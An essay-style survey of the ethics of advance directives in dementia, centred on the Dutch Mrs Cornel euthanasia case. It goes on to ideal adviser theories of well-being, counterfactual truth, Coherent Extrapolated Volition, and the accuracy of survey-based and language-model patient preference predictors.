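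Writing about the dispute in 1999, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questions Dworkin's assumption that patients with dementia lose the ability to form critical interests because they can no longer see their lives as a whole. She argues that valuing something requires less than this. A person values something, rather than merely wanting it, if they think it is good and that it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. They may also feel proud or ashamed depending on whether they live up to it. Many patients who can't tell the story of their lives can still value things in this way, and Jaworska thinks carers should help them act on the values they have left.

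Whether Jaworska's argument applies to Margo then depends on whether she still values anything, and her happiness alone doesn't establish that she does. If she thinks it matters to finish her painting, she has a value now that isn't reflected in the document. If she has only pleasant sensations, Jaworska's argument gives no reason to reject Dworkin's conclusion in her case, and anyone who wants to reject it must go back to Dresser's argument.

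Mrs Cornel may have been a valuer in Jaworska's sense. Wijsbek and Nys describe how she hurried away in shame when someone found that she had soiled another resident's room, and she seems to have thought it important that the "children" behave. Perhaps she still cared about dignity and order, and was miserable because she could achieve neither. If so, her present values were close to those behind her request, even though she could no longer connect them with euthanasia. But these values would also have been a reason to give her simple tasks that let her feel like a teacher again, if the home could have found any that calmed her.

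Unlike Dworkin, Wijsbek and Nys distinguish refusing treatment from requesting euthanasia. They think that giving Margo antibiotics against her written refusal would violate her autonomy, but that declining to kill her would not, because nobody has a right to be killed. A doctor may therefore refuse euthanasia to a contented patient, though they admit that a doctor faced with such a request would have a painful dilemma. Asscher and van de Vathorst argue in their 2019 paper that doctors morally ought to follow a request for euthanasia even when the patient isn't visibly suffering. Dutch law forbids this, and many doctors would refuse. In an advertisement in the national newspapers, 220 doctors said that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it.

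### Dementia as a transformative experience

Emily Walsh's *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (2020) sides with doctors who are reluctant to follow an advance directive when doing so would harm the patient's present well-being. Walsh argues that dementia is a transformative experience, so people who plan for it can't know what it will be like, and their later preferences deserve moral weight. Paul's commentary, *Whose Preferences?*, discusses Walsh's example of Mrs Black. Before developing dementia, Mrs Black does not want life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her family. Afterwards she can't recognise them, but she is content and wants the treatment. Paul concludes that there is "no temporally neutral fact" about what she prefers, only what she preferred before and what she prefers now, and that relatives shouldn't blame themselves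 for failing to find a preference that underlies both.

This is right about Mrs Black as described, because each of her selves has a clear preference. Mrs Cornel's preferences were less clear. Her earlier self had left the timing open, and her later self asked in the afternoon to die, but said "not yet" when a doctor asked her.

Persad (2020), in *Advance Directives and Transformative Experience*, objects that Mrs Black has only mid-stage dementia and can still say what she wants, while Dworkin was writing about severe dementia, where patients usually can't. Persad also doubts that life with dementia is beyond imagining, since some dementias are reversible and people who have recovered could describe theirs. Someone can also reasonably reject a particular transformation, as a woman might welcome motherhood but not emigration. Persad warns that if doctors stopped honouring written requests,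 some people would end their lives earlier, while they still could. This gives even people who agree with Dresser a reason to respect written requests, since patients who trusted that theirs would be honoured might enjoy more good years.

### Authority without a discovery

The Dutch courts made one finding about what Mrs Cornel had wanted, when the District Court concluded from the testimony that she intended to have euthanasia once she had to enter a nursing home. If a forgotten letter in her handwriting had turned up, it might have shown that the court was mistaken.

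Whether Mrs Cornel's later remarks withdrew her request depended on the law, so no letter could prove it either way. If the Dutch parliament had required every patient to confirm the request aloud on the day, Arends would have committed a crime, though Mrs Cornel's hopes in 2015 and her confusion in 2016 would have been the same. The Supreme Court gave her earlier wishes authority over the decision by ruling that the written request kept its force, but it did not find that those wishes represented her whole life.

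Courts do something similar with ordinary wills. A judge can enforce a will that disinherits a son without working out whether his mother would by now have forgiven him. People need to know whose word counts, and a rule can settle that even when there is no further fact about what the person would want. The five bodies that examined Mrs Cornel's request had much the same evidence and disagreed mainly about how clear a document must be before a doctor may act on it. The review committee and the disciplinary boards wanted no room for doubt because death is irreversible, while the criminal courts were willing to interpret an unclear document.

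Asscher and van de Vathorst note that the law also has to treat the earlier and later selves as one person, since otherwise no advance directive could be valid. Wijsbek and Nys defend this on biological grounds, arguing that the woman in the nursing home was the same human being who signed the form. But one human being can want different things at different times, as Joan would if she served, so showing that Mrs Cornel was the same person doesn't show which of her preferences should take priority. Pettigrew's proposal to give each self a weight doesn't settle this either, because somebody would still have to choose the weights.

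### Advance requests since the ruling

The 2020 ruling remains the basis of Dutch practice. *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie's code, allows doctors to treat a written request as the patient's request once the patient can't express their will. Doctors are never obliged to grant it, and a contented patient like Margo doesn't qualify.

Such cases are very rare. Of the 6,361 euthanasia cases that doctors reported in 2019, two involved patients with advanced dementia who had made a written request. *No (true) right to die* gives a figure of six among 8,720 for 2022. That year, 282 people with dementia received euthanasia while they were still competent to ask for it, so doctors rarely had to rely on a dementia patient's written request.

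The ruling hasn't made these decisions easy. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (de Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025), thirty experts in medicine, ethics and law considered eleven statements about such cases over three rounds and agreed on seven. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examined fourteen cases in which doctors considered a written request, and in seven of them the doctors performed euthanasia. In each case they had to weigh the document against what the patient now said and how much the patient seemed to suffer, and many sought reassurance from colleagues.

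Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical aid in dying since 30 October 2024, from people with a serious and incurable illness that will leave them unable to consent. Canada's Criminal Code made no exception for such requests when the scheme began, so Quebec told its prosecutors not to charge doctors who followed the provincial rules. Applicants must describe, with a professional's help, the clinical signs that should later lead a doctor to act, and the doctor must also have reason to believe that the patient is suffering unbearably. Mrs Cornel's phrase about the right time would not be enough, because it names no sign that others could observe. A list of such signs would have given Arends a clearer idea of when the Mrs Cornel of 2015 wanted to die, but Arends would still have had to decide how much it mattered that she kept saying "not yet" in 2016.

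## An imagined adviser who has lived both lives

Mrs Cornel judged life in a nursing home before she had lived in one, and once she lived there she could no longer compare it with anything else. Philosophers have imagined an adviser better able to judge, who is the same person but has full knowledge of every life open to her. They propose that a person really wants whatever this adviser would want for her. If the adviser gave a single answer about an ordeal, there would be a fact about what the person wanted, even though her earlier and later selves disagreed.

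### What the adviser is for

Henry Sidgwick considered an idea like this in 1874. In 1979 Richard Brandt gave it a psychological form, in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Such theories appeal because people often want things by mistake. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a survey of the debate by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, describes someone who wants to drink a glass of what they think is water but is really bleach. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. In both examples, getting what the person wants would harm them.

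In 1986 Peter Railton defined a person's good as what she would want herself to want if she considered her present situation with full and vivid knowledge and without errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011) examines this definition in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. The informed person gives advice because what she would want for herself can differ from what the actual person has reason to do. For example, someone going to the cinema has a reason to look up when the film starts, but a version of her who knows everything has no such reason.

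Some facts would be easy for Joan's adviser to explain. Suppose Joan thinks the shouting lasts all year, but it stops after eight weeks. Suppose she also doesn't know that the marches will leave her knee aching for good. She already dislikes shouting and pain, so she would see why both facts matter. But the main benefit of the army is that she would learn to rely on other people, and at twenty she doesn't much want that.

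Shemmer doubts that the adviser can recommend such a benefit. Someone who has eaten only chocolate ice cream might have an informed self who has tried vanilla and prefers it. Tasting vanilla caused that preference, but Shemmer argues that this doesn't justify recommending vanilla unless it serves some goal the chocolate eater has or should have. The theory can't simply require the adviser to be benevolent either, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which the theory was supposed to define. By Shemmer's standard, the adviser could warn Joan about her knee but couldn't recommend the army for its comradeship. Shemmer therefore thinks the only workable version of Railton's theory falls short of what we ordinarily mean by a person's good.

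### Learning about a life from reports or by living it

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel examined two ways the adviser might get her knowledge and concluded that the whole approach was unworkable.

In his first model, the adviser receives reports. But some experiences are revelatory, and someone can know all the facts about a life and still, in a phrase of Sobel's that Villiger quotes, have "been dead to the import" of them. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, grants that people can't know exactly what an experience is like until they have it, but thinks they can still have well-informed preferences about it, such as a preference not to be mauled by a shark.

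Friedman seems right about the shark, but a mauling has no benefits that a person must first learn to appreciate. Joan's adviser could learn from reports that conscripts come to love the people who carried their packs, but she still wouldn't know how much this should count for Joan. Reports therefore work best for ordeals that are mostly pain.

In Sobel's second model, the adviser lives each life herself. If she remembered the first life during the second, she would tune pianos with memories of the barracks, which isn't the life Joan would have at home. So the adviser undergoes amnesia between lives. She serves, forgets serving, stays at home, and only then remembers both lives.

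Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it. The adviser might remember a contented afternoon in the workshop but, with the army also in mind, find it dull. He also suggests that remembering so much could drive her mad, or that an adviser who had known far better lives might think an ordinary person better off dead. Similarly, a version of Dax Cowart who remembered a hundred sighted lives might despair at being blind, as the young pilot did, and be a worse judge of blindness than the blind lawyer he became.

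Connie Rosati (1995) argues that acquiring the information changes the person who is judging. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) gives the example of someone who must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

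Rosati also doubts that people need to care what the adviser wants. Norlin gives the analogy of a person who hates chocolate. She has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. Joan at twenty could say much the same about advice from someone who has come to love the army.

### Hard life first or easy life first

A simple model shows how the order of the lives could reverse the advice. Suppose that only comradeship and quiet matter. The army offers 10 units of comradeship and 2 of quiet, while life at home offers 2 of comradeship and 10 of quiet. Let *k* be the importance the adviser gives to comradeship, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the remainder going to quiet:

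army = 10*k* + 2(1 − *k*)

home = 2*k* + 10(1 − *k*)

The army scores higher than home whenever *k* is above 0.5. Joan at twenty has a *k* of 0.4, so she prefers to stay at home. The adviser starts with Joan's values, but living in the army moves the adviser's *k* halfway to 1, and living at home moves it halfway to 0.

| Order | *k* at the start | After the first life | After the second life | Advice |
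|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, then home | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Stay at home |
| Home, then army | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Serve |

The adviser who served first prefers home by 7.2 to 4.8, while the one who stayed at home first prefers the army by 6.8 to 5.2. Both have lived both lives, and neither has made a mistake. More experience wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because if an adviser kept alternating between the two, her *k* would end up cycling between about 0.67 after each spell in the army and 0.33 after each spell at home.

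This model gives the most recent life the most weight, but first impressions might matter more. If the second life moved *k* only a tenth of the way, the adviser would end at 0.63 after serving first and at 0.28 after staying at home first. In both cases the adviser would then give the opposite of the earlier advice.

Amnesia removes the effect of order, since both lives start from 0.4. The adviser then has army memories with a *k* of 0.7 and home memories with a *k* of 0.2, and must merge them. If they count equally, her *k* is 0.45 and she recommends home. If the army memories count for more than 60%, she recommends the army. The amnesia procedure doesn't determine how much each set counts, and perhaps nothing determined the weights in the adoption decision either.

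The order wouldn't matter if the two lives taught the adviser facts without changing her values, or if they changed her values by the same total in either order. For example, if the army always raised *k* by 0.3 and home always lowered it by 0.1, she would end at 0.6 in either order and recommend serving. But there's no reason to expect the changes to people's values to add up to the same total in both orders.

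More realistically, one life may be better by every standard the adviser might end up with. Suppose Joan could tune pianos alongside friends, so that home offered 6 units of comradeship instead of 2. The army would then be the better life only if *k* were above two thirds, and both advisers in the table would recommend home. Many ordeals are probably like this. For example, an adviser would recommend pain relief in the bath for a burn patient regardless of the order in which the adviser had lived the two lives.

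### Replies on the adviser's behalf

Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only if the adviser knows everything. The adviser might instead know only what Joan is capable of knowing, and so remain recognisably Joan. But if Joan at twenty can't take in what the veteran values, this adviser can't either, and her advice will favour the earlier self.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. If Joan already wishes she could accept help more easily, she has a reason of her own to listen to an adviser who has learned to do so. Beaulieu's answer doesn't help if she has no such wish.

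In a comment on Muehlhauser and crazy88's survey, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests judging future experiences by a person's present values, including how much they now care about satisfying the desires they will have later, rather than having an adviser live the lives. He notes that if he became addicted to heroin he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want anyone to treat that as a reason to give it to him. His approach removes the effect of the order in which the adviser lives the lives. But it needs some way to distinguish an addict's craving from a veteran's respect for her comrades, since Joan at twenty has neither.

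Other defenders think Sobel asks too much of the adviser. The pseudonymous writer Gwern summarises two such theses in *Against utilitarianism*. Stephen Campbell thinks a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as when people compare flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa thinks the adviser could assess a life without adopting its point of view. Gwern adds that Sobel assumes the adviser must never err, a standard no moral theory could meet. For example, someone's fate might depend on whether a computer program ever stops, and no general method can determine this for every program.

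For Brandt and Railton, a life is good for Joan because the adviser would want it. The adviser isn't trying to discover an independent fact, so allowing for error doesn't help. A reader's comment on Gwern's essay quotes the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch. We have a reason to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would be as good as any other. Likewise, if two equally informed advisers disagree and there is no independent fact about Joan's good, neither of them can be wrong.

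Muehlhauser and crazy88 avoid this difficulty by treating the adviser as a way for an AI to estimate what is good for someone, not as a definition of it. They favour a method inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI simulates many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths. Some of these versions form a parliament that votes and trades. No version needs amnesia, and the versions can negotiate their disagreements. The result still depends on which versions get seats. A parliament with equal numbers of army-first and home-first Joans would split evenly, so one extra seat could decide the vote on her year.

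The best reply seems to be in another comment on Gwern's essay. If some of the nearest well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable for that person. A good theory of well-being needn't rank every pair of lives, just as a good definition of baldness needn't classify every head. On this view, the adviser won't always have an answer, but she is still useful when the order in which she lived the two lives doesn't change her advice. In the original table, there would be no fact about which life is better for Joan, but there would be one if she could tune pianos with friends.

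### Whether there is a fact about the life not lived

Even if everyone agreed on the order, the adviser would still be imaginary. She wants what Joan would have wanted if things had gone differently, and it isn't obvious that claims about what someone would have wanted are always true or false.

Suppose Joan served. On a theory Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968, one of two claims must be true: if the exemption letter had come, she would have been glad of it two years later, or if it had come, she would not have been. To evaluate a counterfactual, we pick the possible world most like ours in which the letter comes, and see what happens there. Joan is either glad in that world or not. Philosophers call the resulting principle conditional excluded middle.

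David Lewis objected, in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, that no single world need be the most similar. He discussed the example of Bizet, a French composer, and Verdi, an Italian one. If they had been compatriots, both might have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. Lewis held that, roughly, a "would" claim is true only if it holds in all the closest worlds. If Joan is glad in some of them and not in others, it is false both that she would have been glad and that she would not have been, though it is true that she might have been glad and might not have been.

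Stalnaker replied in 1981 that such ties are a kind of vagueness. When several worlds are equally close, a claim is true if it holds whichever one we pick, false if it fails whichever one we pick, and otherwise neither. So it is neither true nor false that Joan would have been glad. Yet "either she would have been glad or she would not" is true, because it holds whichever world we pick. The two philosophers disagree about logic, but on both views even a perfect forecaster could not truly predict either outcome.

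Robert Adams raised a different doubt in a 1977 paper on the problem of evil. He argued against the doctrine of the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina that God knows what every free person would choose in every possible situation, including those that never arise. Supporters of the doctrine cited a biblical story in which David, hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God answers yes to both, so David leaves and Saul never comes.

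Adams asked what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. The siege itself can't, because it never happened. Neither logic nor the laws of nature can, if Saul would have been acting freely. Saul's character and intentions support only the claim that he would *probably* have besieged the town, because he might have changed his mind or acted out of character. Adams pointed out that this was enough to give David a good reason to leave.

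One defence of the doctrine, already held by Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, is that it is a basic fact about a person that they would act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Adams couldn't see what such a fact would consist in, though he didn't claim to have refuted the view. Alvin Plantinga replied in 1985 that he was more confident that some of these claims could be true than that every truth needs something to make it true. Alfred Freddoso, who translated Molina, compared such claims to claims about the future. If it can be true today that someone will freely do something tomorrow, although nothing has happened to make it true, perhaps a claim about Saul can be true because the siege would have made it so. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the siege never happens, while tomorrow's act eventually will.

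Adams's argument is about free choices. Joan's gladness isn't exactly a choice, but it would have depended on the many choices she would have made during the two years at home, such as whether to stay with her teacher and whether to write to friends in the army. Determinism wouldn't remove the problem. Even if each precise way the letter could have arrived led to exactly one outcome, "if the letter had come" doesn't specify which way, so Lewis's ties could still arise.

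Most of these views allow a statement of probability to be true when no definite prediction is. For example, it could be true that Joan would have had a 70% chance of ending up glad of the letter once it arrived, but not that she would have ended up glad, since she might have gone either way.

| View | "She would have been glad" | "She would have had a 70% chance of being glad" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False, and so is the claim that she would not have been | True |
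| Stalnaker in 1981 | Neither true nor false | True |
| Adams | Not true | True |
| Suárez and Plantinga | May be true, even if only God knows it | True, but there may be a further fact |

A forecaster who correctly said 70% could have missed something about Joan only if the last view is right. There is a single correct number only if her chance is the same in all the closest worlds. If it were 80% with a letter from a sympathetic doctor and 60% with one sent by clerical error, and neither case was closer to what actually happened, the most anyone could truly say is that her chance would have been between 60% and 80%.

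### Extrapolating what humanity wants

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes giving a version of the adviser's job to an extremely powerful AI, which would act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B plainly helps him, because the Fred who would ask for it differs from the real one only in knowing where the diamond is. But if Fred has lived on a remote island and never heard of AI, working out how he would want one designed means imagining him after years of education, which could produce several different versions of him.

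Yudkowsky uses three rough measures for such cases. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle covers self-contradiction and cases where someone would be unhappy either way, as when they wouldn't want a banana if given one but would complain if they didn't get one.

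Joan's opposite advisers are an example of spread. Yudkowsky says spread can come from quantum randomness, unknown facts, or calculations too hard to carry out. In the last two cases there is an answer that nobody has found, while in the first there may be none. An AI that measured only the spread couldn't tell whether it needed more information or there was nothing more to learn.

Joan would be happy with either outcome, which is close to the opposite of muddle as the banana example illustrates it, where the person would be unhappy with both. Yudkowsky's definition mentions inconsistency, so one could stretch it to cover Joan. But an AI that looked for muddle by predicting complaints would find none in her case.

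Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly limits the AI to what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want in common. Yudkowsky also thought that distant, barely comprehensible future selves should have more power to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would hugely value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand. That is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, though it may not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. By this rule, a prediction that Joan would bitterly regret serving would count for more than a prediction that she would be thankful. Within two days, Yudkowsky changed his mind and decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting instructions.

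Those instructions would still need a method of extrapolation. Yudkowsky intended the AI to use its first method to work out which method people would prefer, then switch to that one. He admitted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final methods, each of which would select itself if used to choose a method, though they might also all lead to much the same result.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher long drawn to the view that people should value what an idealized version of them would value, argues that there may be no single right way to idealize someone. If people had their goals written in a slot in their heads, as an imaginary paperclip-making robot might, we could increase their knowledge while keeping the goals fixed. But human values are a jumble that idealization is supposed to make coherent, so there isn't yet a coherent set of goals to keep fixed.

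Giving people full information could itself change what they want. Carlsmith suspects that a fully informed version of a person would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy, and might want things that person could not understand. What it wanted could also depend on the order in which it learned things, as it does for Joan's adviser. And if facts alone can't tell people what to value, knowing all the facts won't resolve a conflict between two things they value for their own sake.

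We could instead let people's present attitudes determine the procedure. But people have conflicting views about how to reflect, much as they have conflicting desires, and it isn't clear why a wish to be rid of a desire should outrank the desire. They could also be wrong about which procedure to trust. Asking which procedure their idealized selves would choose is circular, and many procedures would pass that test. Someone brainwashed by a captor might sincerely describe the brainwashing as the moment they saw the truth.

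Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that reading a novel would turn her into an egoist. The book contains no false statements or errors of logic. She now thinks reading it would corrupt her, but afterwards she would think it had opened her eyes. We can't say whether her idealized self has read it without first siding with one of these views. Joan's year in the army raises the same problem, because the adviser has to live through it to be fully informed, and doing so changes what she wants.

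Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, and that some indeterminacy may be harmless. He thinks very few of his possible selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. Idealization can rule out a lot without choosing between Joan's two lives. Where it leaves the choice open, he thinks people have to decide for themselves which hypothetical selves to trust. Joan could decide at twenty that the veteran is someone she would like to become, and treat the veteran's gladness as a reason to serve. She could just as reasonably decide the same about the tuner, and the adviser couldn't tell her she had chosen wrongly.

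## AI tools that predict what incapacitated patients would want

When a patient is unconscious or confused and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a relative to judge what the patient would have decided (a "substituted judgment"). Relatives often guess wrong, and many find the task distressing. Some bioethicists have therefore proposed using computers to help predict what the patient would want.

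### Predicting from surveys and from one person's writing

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes an early version of the idea. Its example is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. A doctor would enter these details into a computer, which would estimate how likely he was to want antibiotics, based on what similar people say they would want.

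Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed this in 2014 and called it a patient preference predictor. Funer and Hempeler (2026) explain in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that Rid and Wendler would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and medical experiences, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. They would then use a statistical model to find which characteristics go with which answers. Doctors and relatives could use the model's estimate of what a patient would want as an aid to discussion, as a weak default that a relative could reject simply by objecting, or as a strong default that would stand unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

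Critics replied that a decision about one patient shouldn't depend on what similar people prefer. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares this to sentencing an offender according to how often people of the same race reoffend. Partly to meet this objection, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would take a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and train it further (fine-tune it) on material from one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions. Relatives could ask the model what the patient would want. Its answer might include a reason, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's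 father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke.

| | Survey-based predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | Many people's survey answers, and the patient's age, education, religion and so on | The patient's own writing, records and choices, added to a general language model |
| What it puts out | The probability that the patient would want a treatment | An answer in words, possibly with reasons |
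| What researchers score it against | What competent people say they would want in a hypothetical illness | The same |

Shalowitz and colleagues explain why the last row is the same for both designs. They say the best test would compare a prediction with what patients want while incapacitated, but they see no way to find that out. Researchers therefore describe an illness to people who don't have it, or who can at least still answer, and treat their answers as correct.

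### How often relatives and computers are right

When relatives and other surrogates predict which treatments a patient would want, their answers match the patient's about 68% of the time. The figure comes from a review by Shalowitz and colleagues of 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates responded to 151 scenarios. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, and the surrogate must say whether the patient would want doctors to restart their heart. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

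Shalowitz and colleagues compared the surrogates with a crude rule, which predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment only if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are probably high because these scenarios were easier than the rest, but knowing the patient still gave the surrogates no advantage over the rule.

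The first predictor built with machine learning came from Switzerland. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. They trained one model on demographic data, another on the kind of data found in medical records, and a third on richer information about each person's preferences. Each model predicted whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. That is modest for a yes-or-no question. If 65% of people wanted CPR, for example, a program that always answered yes would be right 65% of the time.

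Tests of language models have given similar figures. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 artificial patients from the answers of people with a history of cancer. GPT-4 (released in 2023) was given 28 of each patient's choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost, then predicted 20 more and got about 70% right. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may well do better, but artificial patients probably choose more consistently than real ones.

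A higher figure comes from outside medicine. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite an experiment in which an AI interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, and language models then answered a social survey on their behalf. The models matched people's answers about 85% as consistently as the people matched their own when they repeated the survey two weeks later. The 85% is relative to each person's own consistency, so if someone repeats 80% of their answers, a model at this level matches 68% of them (0.85 × 0.80). As Marchegiani (2026) points out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the experimenters gave each model the full interview to read instead of fine-tuning it, so the experiment is weak evidence for the design that Earp and colleagues proposed. Earp and colleagues were still working on their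 own prototype in 2026.

### How long treatment preferences last

People who change their answer to a question within two weeks may change it again after a year of illness. Suppose a predictor matches 70% of the answers people give today to a yes-or-no question, and 20% of people later change their answer. If the changes are unrelated to the predictor's mistakes, it will match 62% of the later answers (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

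Two reviews of how often people change their preferences about end-of-life care seem to disagree. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Preferences were generally more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 later studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of these studies, at least half the patients changed a goal or preference.

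The reviews conflict less than these figures suggest, because Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed at least once, even if they later changed back. By that measure, asking more often reveals more change. If patients have a 10% chance of changing between one interview and the next, 10% will have changed at least once after two interviews, but 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, after seven. Murali and colleagues found that each additional interview was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed. They conclude that infrequent interviews miss real changes, which is probably true, but a doctor needs to know how many patients' preferences on the day of the decision differ from their earlier answers.

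Illness does not seem to push preferences in a consistent direction that a predictor could correct for. Auriemma and colleagues identified nine studies of changes in health and found no consistent relationship with changes in preference. Murali and colleagues found several relationships, but in different directions. In one study, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to switch from wanting a longer life to wanting a better one. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to wanting aggressive treatment. Patients who had recently been in hospital tended to switch to wanting to die at home, while in a different study, those with poor well-being tended to switch to wanting to die in an institution.

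The wish to live longer may be less stable than other wishes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* tracked frail older people for 24 weeks. Only 33 of 54 (61%) gave a stable rating to the importance of extending life, while at least 80% gave stable ratings to comfort, independence and three other goals.

The strongest evidence that preferences are stable comes from a Dutch study, *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018), which followed more than 5,700 people with advance directives for six years. After events such as an illness or a bereavement, about 97% or 98% said that their preferences hadn't changed or had become stronger. But the participants were members of two associations with firm and opposing views about the end of life. The researchers also asked them whether their preferences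 had changed instead of comparing their earlier and later answers, so people who had forgotten an old preference could sincerely report that it was the same.

These studies show that many people keep their preferences through serious illness, so a predictor trained on people's earlier answers will often predict their later answers correctly. But everyone in the studies could still answer questions, so the results don't show how much preferences change when someone loses the capacity to decide.

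### Which answer is the right one

A prediction can be accurate about what people say they would want while healthy, or about what they want once they are ill. Suppose researchers ask 100 healthy people whether they would want antibiotics for pneumonia if they had dementia and no longer recognised their families. Eighty say no and 20 say yes. Suppose also that 50 of the 80 would change their minds once they were living in that condition, and that nobody else would. A predictor that matched all 100 healthy answers would match only 50 people's preferences during the illness. A program that always answered yes would match only 20 of the healthy answers, but 70 of the later preferences.

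People therefore score worse on the usual test when they correctly predict that a patient will change their mind. By this test, Andrea Rubin's friends were right to say she wouldn't want treatment, and her father's decision was a mistake, even though she is now glad of it.

How much this matters depends on the illness. Someone in a permanent coma presumably has no current preference that could conflict with their earlier one. A heavily sedated patient who might recover has no current preference either, but may later approve or disapprove of the treatment. A patient with dementia may have a preference now, as Mrs Cornel perhaps did in her nursing home. If so, doctors can learn something about it by talking to the patient and watching how they spend their days, whereas the predictor can only estimate what the patient's earlier self would have wanted.

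According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, researchers are competing to build more personalised predictors because they assume that finer data will bring them closer to patients' true preferences. More data of the same sort would bring a predictor closer to the 100 answers people gave while healthy. But the predictor would still be right about only 50 people once they were ill, because emails written before an illness are mostly evidence of what their author thought then.

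Researchers could collect more useful data by interviewing people before they became ill and again during the illness or after recovery. A doctor might use a predictor trained on both sets of answers to estimate a 90% chance that a patient would have refused antibiotics if asked when she was healthy, and a 70% chance that she wants them now. These predictions would be valuable, particularly if they agreed. If they differed, the doctor could not learn from further interviews which to follow, because both might be correct.

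Data also can't supply an answer that a patient never had. If a man would have refused a ventilator after talking to one doctor and accepted it after talking to another, a prediction of 60% may be the most anyone can truthfully say. An unstable prediction doesn't prove that he was undecided, though. As Sharadin notes, a language model's answers can change with the politeness or punctuation of the question, so the instability may come from the model. Sharadin also points out that developers could reasonably build a personalised predictor using different emails and training methods, and that the resulting versions would make different predictions about the same patient. Choosing the version that best matched his past statements wouldn't help if those statements didn't settle what he would want.

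### What critics and proponents say about changed values

Sharadin's main technical objection is that a model that can predict text can't necessarily predict preferences. Earp and colleagues had argued that language models are built for prediction, and so should be able to predict medical preferences if they have good enough data. Sharadin replies that climate models are built for prediction too, and nobody would expect them to predict medical preferences however much data they had. This comparison overstates the difference, since people express their preferences in text and not in the weather, and Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that language models can pick up some of them. But Sharadin is right that more data can't always make up for training a model on the wrong task. More data also can't always help if it comes from the wrong self, such as the patient before an illness changed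 what they want.

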